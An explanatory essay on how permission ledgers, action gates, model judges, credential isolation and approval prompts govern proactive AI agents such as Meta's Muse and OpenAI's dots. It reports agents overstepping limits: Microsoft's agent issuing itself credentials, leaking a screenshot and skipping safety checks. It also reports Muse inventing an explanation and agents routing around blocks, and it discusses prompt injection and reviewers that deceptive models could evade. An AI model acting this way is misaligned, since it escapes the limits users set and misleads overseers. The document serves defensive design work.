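Suppose Ana has also paid every water bill for a year. The agent has no permission to pay the next one, but it can predict with near certainty that she will pay it, so making the agent ask might seem pointless.

One reason to do so is that Ana glanced at each bill before she paid it and would have stopped if something looked odd. Her bank records show the twelve payments but not these checks, so an agent that merely continued the payments would leave out the step that made them safe.

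The agent's own actions would also soon become part of the pattern. If it paid a bill and Ana didn't object, perhaps because she hadn't noticed, it could treat her silence as further evidence that it is allowed to pay.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, arguing that constant requests for consent defeat the purpose of an agent. An app can request all its permissions at installation only if its needs are predictable, and an agent's often aren't. Asking during use works for apps that need only a few permissions, such as access to the phone's location. But an agent may need several pieces of personal information for a single task, and people tire of constant prompts.

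Wu's team asked 205 people to decide what a futuristic assistant could share in various scenarios, then built a system to predict such decisions. The system was correct in 85.1% of all cases and in 94.4% of its high-confidence predictions. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions, and a history of one to four queries improved that by 10.8%.

This could spare people many questions, such as whether a travel site may have their date of birth. But it isn't accurate enough for payments. Even the confident predictions were wrong about one time in 18, and in the earlier example Ana's agent should act without asking only if the chance of error was below one in 40. Wu and colleagues apply their method only to data access and say that actions in the outside world need separate treatment. They also found that participants often allowed too much or too little, so a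 system that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

Both sides can have much of what they want if the agent uses predictions to propose rules. After the twelfth water bill, it could ask Ana whether it may pay future bills of up to €60 until the end of June. One answer would replace several months of questions, and Ana would still be the one giving permission. The agent can also safely use predictions to be more cautious, by asking first when it expects Ana to object to a payment that her rule allows.

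### Surprise after consent

Users can knowingly give a permission and still be surprised by what an agent does with it. *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*, a September 2026 security newsletter from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the seller's home address. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard, but Muse didn't tell the seller that anyone had come, and the buyer left angry and without the keyboard.

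The man had asked for the sale, so Muse didn't start this task on its own. But he apparently hadn't expected it to settle the price or give out his address, though both are ordinary parts of selling something second-hand. Setting a minimum price and requiring Muse to ask before sharing his address would have prevented most of the trouble. These conditions are much easier to think of in hindsight, and an agent that also chose what to sell would need even more of them.

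In other cases it is unclear whether the agent exceeded its permission. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also mentions a technology columnist who reported that Muse had read his private messages without explicit permission, which Meta denied. In the blog post *Muse privacy and trust*, the software developer Reece (2026) describes trying to reproduce this on a Mac. The operating system blocked access to the message database unless the user had granted a special permission, and trying to get around the block through another program brought up a further prompt. Reece was fairly confident that Muse couldn't read the database without permission, but could not establish what had happened. Muse made this harder by making up the explanation that it had read the columnist's notifications.

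Notifications came up again in November. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on internal posts by Meta's employees. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she was sure she had never given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta replied that Android users have to opt in to such access, and that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Whichever account is right, the word "notifications" poorly describes what the user gives away, because a notification can display the text of an otherwise encrypted message.

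Another employee was chatting with Muse about weather and tides for fishing when Muse gave the balances of two accounts to the cent. According to Ma, messages of this kind turned out to be hallucinations. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. Someone who receives such a message can't tell whether the agent has looked at their bank account or made up the figure. A permission ledger would show whether the agent was allowed to look at the account, but finding out whether it did would require a reliable record of what it accessed.

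### People who never agreed

Ana's sister has not agreed to let the assistant read her messages. Ferreira points out that a user cannot consent on behalf of the colleagues, relatives, visitors or bystanders who appear in the same channels. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* makes the same point about devices that continuously record sound and video. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Muse could build up a memory of users' friends, family and contacts, who have no way to opt out.

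Anyone who writes to Ana arguably accepts that she will read the message, remember it and perhaps mention it to someone else. Human secretaries have always read their employers' letters too, but they don't usually store every letter on another company's computers, where software can search it years later. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that Meta by default uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models, and those interactions may include things a friend wrote in confidence. The scale is different too. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by late November, so several of the sister's friends might have agents that collect information about her.

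Chen and colleagues call someone in her position a "data subject", meaning a person whom the data describes but who neither owns the account nor takes part in the authorization. In their example of an automated insurance claim, the record must show that an agent accessed such a person's data and on whose authority. That would make the access easier to investigate. For a personal assistant, however, the person named would usually be the user, and Ferreira objects that the user has no authority to consent for other people.

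Ferreira would let an agent use its inferences about other people to understand the situation, but not as evidence of the user's own state. If Ana's sister writes that she is worried about money, the agent shouldn't conclude that Ana is worried too. This protects Ana from a mistake but does little for her sister's privacy.

Separate permissions for reading, storing, interpreting and sharing messages could protect people better. Ana might let the assistant read her sister's messages to remind Ana to reply, but forbid it to store them, draw conclusions about her sister or pass anything on. She would lose some convenience, since the assistant couldn't use an old message to suggest a birthday present. Providers should still make the stricter setting the default, because Ana would get the convenience of a looser one while her sister bore much of the risk.

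## Checks that stand between the agent and the outside world

Ana's rule permits one electricity payment a month of up to €120. To enforce it, some part of the system has to compare each proposed payment with the rule in the ledger and hold back those that don't fit. The simplest design puts the rule in the agent's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. An action gate instead makes the comparison outside the agent's main model, and every outgoing action has to pass through it.

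### Why the agent shouldn't be its own judge

Whatever misled a model into proposing an action will probably mislead it again when it checks that action. If the fraudster's bill has convinced the model that Ana owes money, the payment will still look correct on a second reading. Meta admits in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that an earlier version of the model behind Muse was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent.

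Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a system at OpenAI in which a second agent reviews a coding agent's proposed actions. They separated the two roles because developers optimize the coding agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle.

Microsoft met the problem in practice with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Four failures led the company to redesign it, and none of them involved an attacker:

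- When the agent's access to a code repository expired, it arranged a new login for itself and saved the resulting credentials, although only a separate part of the system should have granted it access.
- It had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the picture to a free service on the public internet.
- While reading a customer's code, it came across a secret credential. It repeated the credential in its report and also stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
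- It had instructions to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which that had been safe.

In each case the agent was trying to do its job. Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, and moved the controls where the agent can't inspect or change them. Instructions still make a bad action less likely but can't rule it out. A company has little reason to invent failures of its own product, so its reports of these incidents are more convincing than any claim that the new design prevents them.

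### From a proposal to a decision

Suppose the assistant wants to pay February's bill of €96, which gives a new account number. A gate could handle the payment like this:

1. The main model submits a structured request that contains the action, the amount, the recipient's account and the message it relied on. No money moves yet.
2. The gate looks up Ana's rule in the permission ledger. The amount fits, but the account number isn't the one she confirmed, and in that case her rule requires a question.
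3. The gate assesses the risk. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, and the only evidence for the new number is the email that asks for the money.
4. It allows the payment, refuses it or refers it to Ana. Here it refers it to her.
5. If she agrees, the gate sends exactly the request she approved and records what it did.

The gate has to examine the request itself, not the agent's description of it, because an agent that has misread a bill will also describe the payment wrongly. It should do this immediately before the action. If it approved a payment at midnight and the agent sent it at eight, Ana's flatmate might have paid the bill in between. Microsoft similarly wants checks as close as possible to each effect, because an agent can change its plan between any two steps, and approving only the plan leaves the steps that follow unchecked.

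Microsoft assesses risk by considering the operation, its target and the evidence. The same restart command is routine on a disposable test machine but could be disastrous on one that a hospital depends on. Missing evidence has to count against an action. In the shutdown incident, the agent treated two checks that it couldn't complete as if they made no difference.

The gate can only catch actions that conflict with something on record. It would block the assistant from sending Ana's bank statements to a price-comparison site, because she has never permitted that. But it would let the assistant pay the March bill she disputed by phone, because neither the gate nor the assistant has a record of the call.

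The assistant also has to check whose permission counts. If Ana's flatmate shares the assistant, she shouldn't be able to pay her own phone bill from Ana's account just because the assistant has access to it. Microsoft's agent serves whole teams, so the company faced this confused-deputy problem on a larger scale. Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow a requester's authority, but the agent may never widen it. Before it starts reasoning, the agent gets only the tools, credentials and memories that the requester's role allows.

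### Fixed rules and model judges

A gate can apply fixed rules, use a second AI model, or do both. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input, so people can test it and find out afterwards why it allowed something. Microsoft prefers fixed rules where they are sufficient. Its agent can read without asking, needs a person's approval to change anything, and cannot delete. OpenAI has a similar default rule for workspace agents, a business product separate from dots. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent by default asks before every change it makes in a connected app, though some apps let the customer turn these requests off or set them for particular actions.

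Such rules are crude. A rule that covers every email requires the same approval for a note to Ana's dentist as for a letter of resignation, and people who tire of the questions may loosen the rule too far. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Because Python is a general programming language, this rule permits almost anything.

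A second model can take circumstances into account. In Auto-review, the system that Trębacz and colleagues built, a coding agent works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and no network. When the agent wants to do something outside it, a reviewer considers the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effect. OpenAI illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from internal use:

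| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after the reviewer approved | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 questions instead of three. These figures measure convenience but don't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

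Trębacz and colleagues measured safety with artificial cases because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped without an attacker's help, for instance by making an irreversible change. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to steal secrets, upload data or run an outsider's code. That figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious.

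A reviewer that refuses 90.3% of bad actions lets 9.7% through on the first attempt. If an agent tried three different ways to reach the same bad result, and the reviewer had an independent 9.7% chance of missing each, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.903³, or about 26%. Agents do try again after a refusal, and OpenAI's coding agent then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Because retrying can also get a bad action through, Auto-review stops the agent after repeated refusals.

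A model judge may also share the agent's errors. OpenAI's reviewer is a coding agent of the same kind, running on GPT-5.4. Two models from one company may have learned the same mistaken assumptions, and even unrelated models can be misled by the same false document. In an invented example, Ana's assistant proposes 100 wrong payments, 60 because of slips such as a misread amount and 40 because of convincing false bills. The judge catches 95% of the slips but only 20% of the false bills, because it reads the same emails as the assistant. It stops 57 + 8 = 65 payments and lets 35 through. If the developers had tested it only on slips, they would have expected it to miss only five of the 100.

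A fixed rule that compares each account number with the one Ana confirmed would stop every false bill that names a different account. It would miss a wrong amount within her limit, which the judge is good at finding. The two kinds of check therefore work best together, especially if they use different information. The judge should be able to refuse or refer an action that the rules allow, but not approve one that they forbid.

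Microsoft is building an independent guard that will score each change by operation, target and evidence, so that low-risk changes no longer have to wait for a person. The company calls this the least settled part of its design.

Auto-review also takes account of the user's request, which a proactive agent's judge would lack, and approves some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them. When Ana's assistant pays a bill at night, the judge has her standing permission and the assistant's explanation, but no request to compare with the payment. OpenAI's test results may therefore be too optimistic for such an agent. Even for coding, Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, because human and automated testers found ways to mislead it. They add that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such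 a model could make its requests look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not monitor.

### Using credentials without holding them

A gate is of limited use if the agent has Ana's bank password, because the agent, or anyone who tricks it, might use the password somewhere the gate doesn't cover. Credential isolation lets an agent log in without having the password.

In Microsoft's version, the agent's tools request authentication as usual but receive only a meaningless placeholder. When a tool sends a request, a separate program at the boundary checks that the placeholder matches the tool call, destination and operation, then adds a short-lived real credential to the request. Each placeholder works once, and the credential never enters the agent's files, memory or model. This addresses the incident in which the agent arranged its own login, because the system now issues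 and renews credentials where the agent can't reach them.

Isolation prevents theft but not misuse, since a one-use credential works just as well for a false bill as for a genuine one. Secrets can also reach an agent as ordinary text, like the credential that Microsoft's agent found in a customer's code. Ana's mailbox probably contains login codes and password reset links, so an assistant that reads all her mail could have access to her other accounts without ever seeing a password. Microsoft is trying out a filter that removes recognizable secrets before the model receives them.

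### How Muse separates the agent from its safeguards

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine (VM), a computer simulated in software, that runs in Meta's cloud. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta designed the VM assuming that the agent may be under attack. The VM holds the agent, the user's data and the credentials for any services the user has connected, divided into two areas.

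Muse's main program runs in an isolated area called the runtime cell, together with all of Muse's tools and the user's working files. The cell has its own file system and network connection. Its administrator has only an ordinary user's rights outside the cell, whereas a Linux administrator normally controls the whole computer. Muse lacks the system privileges to trace other programs or manage the network, and a filter blocks some of its requests to the core of the operating system.

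The safeguards run outside the cell. One service uses its own models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection and for severe risks. The credentials are also outside the cell. Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, including passwords that a user types into Muse's browser. For purchases, the payment service Link can generate a single-use card number so the shop doesn't get the real one.

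Sentinel, which Meta describes as a separate agent on the same machine, sits between the cell and the internet. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user for permission when necessary. Sheasha adds that Muse can't override Sentinel.

A check on all outgoing traffic suits Muse because Muse can write new tools and connections to other services, and can edit itself. Rules that applied only to a list of known tools wouldn't cover one that Muse had just written. The disadvantage is that Sentinel may receive only a web request to a shop or a bank, and has to work out what the request will do. Since Meta calls Sentinel an agent, it presumably uses a model for at least some of these judgments and can make the same sorts of mistakes as OpenAI's reviewer.

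Meta and Microsoft use their strongest isolation in different places. Microsoft runs the agent's code in its own small VM and keeps the safeguards outside that VM. It rejected containers, a lighter form of isolation, because a container shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. Meta's Muse uses a VM to separate one user from another, but within that VM only a container separates the agent from Sentinel and the stored credentials. A serious flaw in the operating system could therefore matter more for Muse, although the filter and the missing privileges are meant to reduce that risk.

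### How dots read, act and ask

OpenAI limits a dot more tightly when it acts entirely on its own initiative. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a dot looks for ways to help when its user isn't working with it, by reading connected apps with read-only tools. OpenAI calls this proactive research. In *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, Southern (2026) adds that dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

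In one of OpenAI's examples, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The dot could notice the omission just by reading and could keep the draft on its own computer, so neither step needed his approval. It had to ask before sending the invoice because that would affect someone else.

OpenAI's dots can do more than read when they work towards a goal that the user has set. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes dots that suggest or complete the next steps in a project and ask for approval before sensitive actions. Users can set preferences for how a dot acts through Custom Rules, and OpenAI adds a separate check before the dot acts. Each dot also has its own protected workspace. Ortiz reports that purchases through Wallet, ChatGPT's payment feature, need the user's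 approval.

Ana might use a Custom Rule to let her dot draft any reply but make it get her approval before it writes to her landlord. How well this protects her depends on how the rule is enforced. If software outside the model blocks the message, the rule works like her €120 limit. If the rule is only an instruction to the model, the model may misapply it or planted text may override it, and Ana then depends on the separate check. The test results for Auto-review show what OpenAI can achieve with such a check on coding agents, but they don't show how well one would work on dots, which handle private mail and household bills.

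### Who sets the rules and who can see the data

The two products have similar safeguards, but differ in what they restrict most firmly:

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without a question | Unprompted suggestions and work towards the user's goals | Read-only background research, and work that the user lets the dot do alone |
| What needs approval | Sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase | Sensitive actions, including purchases through Wallet |
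| What the user can set | Access for each app, for example to read mail but not send it | Connected apps and Custom Rules |
| What the company adds | Sentinel, which checks everything sent to the internet | A separate check before the dot acts |

OpenAI's firmest limit gives a dot only reading tools when it is looking for something useful to do without the user taking part. Meta's is Sentinel, which checks all traffic to the internet, regardless of who started the task. For Ana's three o'clock payment, the read-only limit seems safer because the dot cannot pay during background research, whereas Sentinel has to detect that the payment is wrong or needs her approval. But Sentinel should also catch harmful traffic during a task she requested.

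The company behind each product decides which actions count as sensitive. Most people would include purchases, but they may disagree about accepting a meeting invitation or telling a buyer where the seller lives. At work, the employer also has a say. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out, so an employee may get one without the employer actively approving it.

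None of these barriers necessarily keeps data from the provider. Sheasha writes that Muse sends limited data out of the VM when needed to run the model or monitor the service. Meta promises not to share conversations or the VM's data with its advertising systems, and users can opt out of having their interactions train its models. These commitments limit how Meta uses data that it can access. In September the company announced a Confidential VM for later in the year, encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can technically access the current version. The protection will also depend on how Meta runs the model, because text sent to the model may leave the encrypted VM in readable form.

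OpenAI is in a similar position with dots. It runs the cloud computers and models they use, and each dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user. A protected workspace can keep out strangers and other customers' dots while OpenAI's own systems still process everything the dot reads.

### Why read-only work can still do harm

A read-only limit restricts what an agent can change but not what it can learn. If Ana's dot looks for ways to help, it may read messages about her health, her debts and her sister's divorce to find one overdue invoice. It needs no approval because it changes nothing, but the information has now passed through a system that could store it or draw conclusions from it. The Muse reminder about a Signal message, described earlier, upset a Meta employee even though Muse had sent nothing to anyone else.

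Reading can also disclose information. A search company can see what the agent searches for, and a price comparison may reveal what Ana already pays. Microsoft's agent was only trying to read a screenshot when it sent the image to an outside service. A limit on changes to Ana's mail and calendar would not prevent this kind of disclosure, so a read-only agent also needs a limit on where it can send information. Microsoft now blocks all outgoing connections from the agent's environment except those it has approved.

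What an agent reads also determines what it later proposes. Sellers in Wang and colleagues' experiments steered recommendations this way. A dot with only reading tools could find a false bill overnight and ask Ana about it at breakfast. The read-only limit would keep her money safe until then, but the fraudster's demand would look to her like a helpful reminder from her own assistant.

Some safeguards could reduce these risks and still allow background research. Ana could connect only the folder that contains her bills, and the dot could discard whatever it didn't use. The dot could also show her the original email beside its proposal and point out that the account number is new.

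### What outsiders have tested

Almost everything known about these designs comes from the companies that built them. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha admits that giving it access to their inboxes and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta then strengthened Muse using its own tests, simulated attacks and reports from a private bug bounty programme, which pays security researchers for finding flaws.

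Problems continued after the launch. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) drew on internal posts by Meta's employees, at least one from November. Besides the Signal reminder and the unfamiliar bank balances, staff received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and products they hadn't ordered. Some feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts.

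If the messages had contained another user's data, the isolation between users would have failed at its main purpose. Ma reports a less alarming explanation, that messages of this kind were hallucinations, and *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) relays Meta's description of the mishaps as isolated incidents. The posts alone can't show which explanation is right. Sentinel might not have helped even if it worked exactly as Meta describes, because it is meant to control what Muse does on the internet. These messages went to Muse's own users, and the problem was that their contents were false or came from an unexpected source.

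On launch day Meta opened the bug bounty to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Rewards this large give skilled outsiders a good reason to look for flaws and suggest that Meta doesn't consider the problem solved. But the amounts are maximums, and they don't show how often attacks succeed. To measure that, outsiders would have to run a known set of attacks and publish how many got through and how often the gate blocked legitimate work.

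The developer Reece tried to reproduce Muse's reported reading of private messages. This was an outside test, but it mainly examined the permissions on a Mac, not Sentinel. OpenAI describes a separate check for dots, but so far this is the company's account of its own safeguard. Reynar discusses the background research at some length, but relies on OpenAI's statements and works for a company that sells its own assistant.

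Microsoft's redesign has had gaps too. The company found that its agent could still carry out a blocked action by another route, and that an outside tool could change its own behavior after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps and expects to find more. Ordinary use may expose flaws like these sooner than a bug bounty would. A bounty pays people to attack a system, and none of the agent's four original failures needed an attacker.

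## Asking the user to approve an action

The gate has held February's €96 payment for Ana's approval because the account number is new. Suppose the request on her phone reads "Your electricity bill is due. Shall I pay your supplier €96 as usual?" Ana taps yes on her way to work. The request didn't mention the new account number, which was the only reason for asking her.

### What Ana needs to see

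The agent wrote that message, and it had already accepted the bill as genuine. It would be safer for the gate to compose the request from the payment itself and the bank's records:

| Part of the request | What Ana sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Transfer €96.00 from your current account to the account ending 0932 |
| What is unusual | Your earlier payments to this company went to the account ending 2208 |
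| Reason | An email that arrived at 2:47 a.m. (open the original). You did not ask for this payment |
| Consequences | The bank usually cannot reverse a transfer. If you do nothing, no money moves. The bill is due on 16 February |
| Validity | This payment only, until 11 a.m. today |

Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, advises developers to show the user "the arguments, not the model's story". The arguments are the values that an agent passes to a tool, such as the amount and the account number.

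People often go along with an agent's account. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Experts can reasonably differ on such choices, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but its randomly assigned preference was no evidence of which option was better.

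Models can be swayed in the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in the user's place. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. When the developers added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions.

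Ana still needs some explanation, because she can't judge an account number until she can compare it with the old one. Once she sees that the account is new, she can phone the company on the number from an old bill.

### Tying the approval to one payment

If the amount changes from €96 to €960 after Ana agrees, her approval should no longer count. The gate can enforce this with a digital fingerprint, a short value calculated from the amount, the account and the time limit. If any of these changes, so does the fingerprint. Ana's phone signs the fingerprint when she approves. Just before the payment is sent, the gate recalculates the fingerprint, checks that it matches the signed one, and marks the approval as used so that it can't authorize a second payment.

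Banks in the European Union already do something similar for online payments, with some exemptions. They have to show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

Without such a tie, a model may have to judge how far an earlier approval extends, and models are not very good at this. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which didn't cover overwriting the code's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before.

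### Approval on a separate device

Holloran also distinguishes approval from authorization. A yes should count only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. Ana's flatmate might pick up her unlocked phone and tap the button. An assistant with access to Ana's email could even approve its own request by opening an approval link sent there. Approval codes in text messages have a similar weakness if the assistant can read her notifications.

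Out-of-band approval avoids this by sending the question through a channel that the agent can't use. One standard for it is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation completed in 2021. It lets a program ask for a user's approval without opening a login page in front of them, so the program and the user can be on different devices. For Ana's payment it would work like this:

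1. At three in the morning, the assistant authenticates itself to the bank's authorization server and sends a request that identifies Ana and the permission it wants.
2. The server checks the request and returns a reference number and an expiry time. The assistant has no access to the account yet.
3. The bank sends a notification to Ana's phone. After breakfast she opens the banking app, proves her identity with a fingerprint or PIN, reads the payment details and accepts or declines.
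4. Meanwhile, the assistant asks the server at intervals whether she has answered. Alternatively, the server can notify the assistant or send it the result directly.
5. If Ana accepts, the server issues an access token, and the assistant uses it to make the payment. If she declines or the time runs out, it gets an error.

The main contents of the assistant's request might be:

```
scope=openid payments:send
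login_hint=ana
binding_message=K7Q2
requested_expiry=28800
```

The eight hours requested in the last line would give Ana until 11 a.m. to answer. But `payments:send` is the same broad scope as before, and a token for it could be used to pay someone else. The bank can solve this by combining CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests, so that the request and the token both specify €96 and the account ending 0932.

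CIBA suits situations in which the user expects to be asked. For instance, a customer phones the bank, and the employee starts a request that appears on the customer's phone. The `binding_message` is a short text meant to appear on both devices so that the customer can check that the request belongs to this call. At breakfast Ana has only one screen, so she has nothing to compare K7Q2 with.

The standard also lets a user have a secret code, as an optional safeguard against unwanted requests. A program must include the code in its request before the server will contact the user. Ana can't supply the code while she is asleep, and if she stores it with the assistant, the code no longer shows that she wanted the request.

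Unwanted approval requests are dangerous. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. The request went to the right person on the right device, so identifying the approver did not prevent the attack.

### Questions the user did not expect

If Ana has just told her assistant to pay a bill, she knows what the payment is for and only has to check the details. If the assistant asks to pay a bill unprompted, she must first work out why it is asking, which means remembering which bill this is, whether she or her flatmate has already paid it, and whether she was going to query it. In Chen and colleagues' picnic example, a consent screen puzzled the user a day after they gave the instruction behind it, whereas Ana gave no instruction at all.

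Banks teach customers to distrust unexpected demands for money. Ana may gradually learn to trust them, because a proactive agent regularly sends her unexpected requests for money and nearly all of them are genuine. A fraudster could then imitate either the electricity company's bills or the agent's requests. It would help if real requests always appeared in the same place, such as her banking app, and never contained a link.

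A yes-or-no question also leaves out other answers. Ana may want to wait for a corrected bill or tell the assistant that her flatmate is paying. If the only choices are "approve" and "decline", she has to start a separate conversation to explain, and on a busy morning she may just approve.

Even useful messages take time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Few households use agents that heavily, but Ana may have less patience for questions about her bills than an employee has for reports.

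### Notifying, asking and requesting review

The assistant can contact Ana without asking her to approve anything. LangChain's design for ambient agents distinguishes three ways of involving the user, which it calls notify, question and review:

| Form | February's bill | What Ana's reply permits |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | "Your electricity company's bill gives a new account number." | Nothing, as no reply is needed |
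| Question | "Has the company told you that it changed banks?" | Nothing yet, but the agent can use the answer |
| Review | The full payment, with the choice to approve, edit or reject it | This payment, as shown or as edited |

A notification interrupts Ana least, but leaves her to do the work. A question is quick to answer, and her answer can include something only she knows, such as what the company said on the phone. A review takes the most effort, but only a review shows her what will happen.

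A user's answer to a question is easy to mistake for approval of an action. If Ana answers "yes, they changed banks", the agent has better evidence that the bill is genuine, but she hasn't agreed to pay it today or from this account. The agent should either use a permission she has already given or send her the payment for review.

Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, describes in Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *LIVE* how a user could go back to the tenth of a hundred steps, correct it and have the agent continue from there. This would help if the assistant made its mistake long before the payment, for instance by misreading who pays which bill. Chase also wants requests to collect in an "agent inbox", where the user can open each one for details. He values the user's replies because an agent can learn from them. That is a good reason to let Ana edit a proposal instead of only rejecting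 it, though the gate must then tie her approval to the edited version.

### How carefully people check

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mainly reports whether the agent asked for approval at all. In tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For more critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. The tests did not measure whether a user would notice a wrong amount. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, the agent also had a "Watch Mode" that paused it when the user became inactive or left the conversation. This would prevent an assistant from working on such sites overnight while the user slept.

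In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate is consistent with careful reading, since a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of the requests if 97% are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command. But someone may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates doesn't directly measure how carefully people read.

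An experiment in the same article gives much stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

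Auto mode, the classifier that Anthropic was promoting, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Humans refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so tired reviewers added almost nothing to the automatic check.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than Ana would be with her savings. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Low stakes less easily explain the fall over a session, since the testers had no more at stake early on than later. But Ana might see five requests in a week rather than fifty in an afternoon, and the experiment can't show how quickly people tire at the slower pace.

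Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks already bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues also saw frustrated users at OpenAI switch to a mode with no enforced limits. The equivalent for Ana would be to allow all payments because she was tired of being asked.

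### A few requests read carefully

Suppose Ana's assistant sends her 100 requests over several months, and 10 of them are for actions she wouldn't want. She reads 20% of the requests and catches 90% of the unwanted actions in those she reads. On average she reads two of the 10 and stops 1.8, or 18% of all the unwanted actions.

The assistant's developers then change the system so that it sends Ana only 10 requests, which contain 8 of the 10 errors. It carries out the other 90 actions without asking. Ana reads all 10 requests and again catches 90% of the errors in them, so she stops 7.2 of the 10 errors, or 72%.

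The share of errors that she stops is the product of three numbers:

share stopped = share of errors sent to her × share of requests she reads × share of errors she catches when reading

In the original system this is 1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and in the new one 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The improvement depends on how well the system picks out risky actions. If it chose 10 requests at random, they would contain about one error, and Ana would stop only 9% of all errors, half as many as before. To match the original result, the system would have to send her at least 20% of the errors, assuming she starts reading every request she gets.

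Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of the real overeager actions in its test set, close to the 80% assumed here. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions were wrong, a classifier with those rates would send Ana about 8 wrong actions and 40 harmless ones to review. With five in six requests harmless, she might lose interest again, but 48 requests are far easier to read than 10,000.

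But the 83% may overstate how well the classifier works. The test set contained only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Like Auto-review, the classifier could also compare each action with a user's request.

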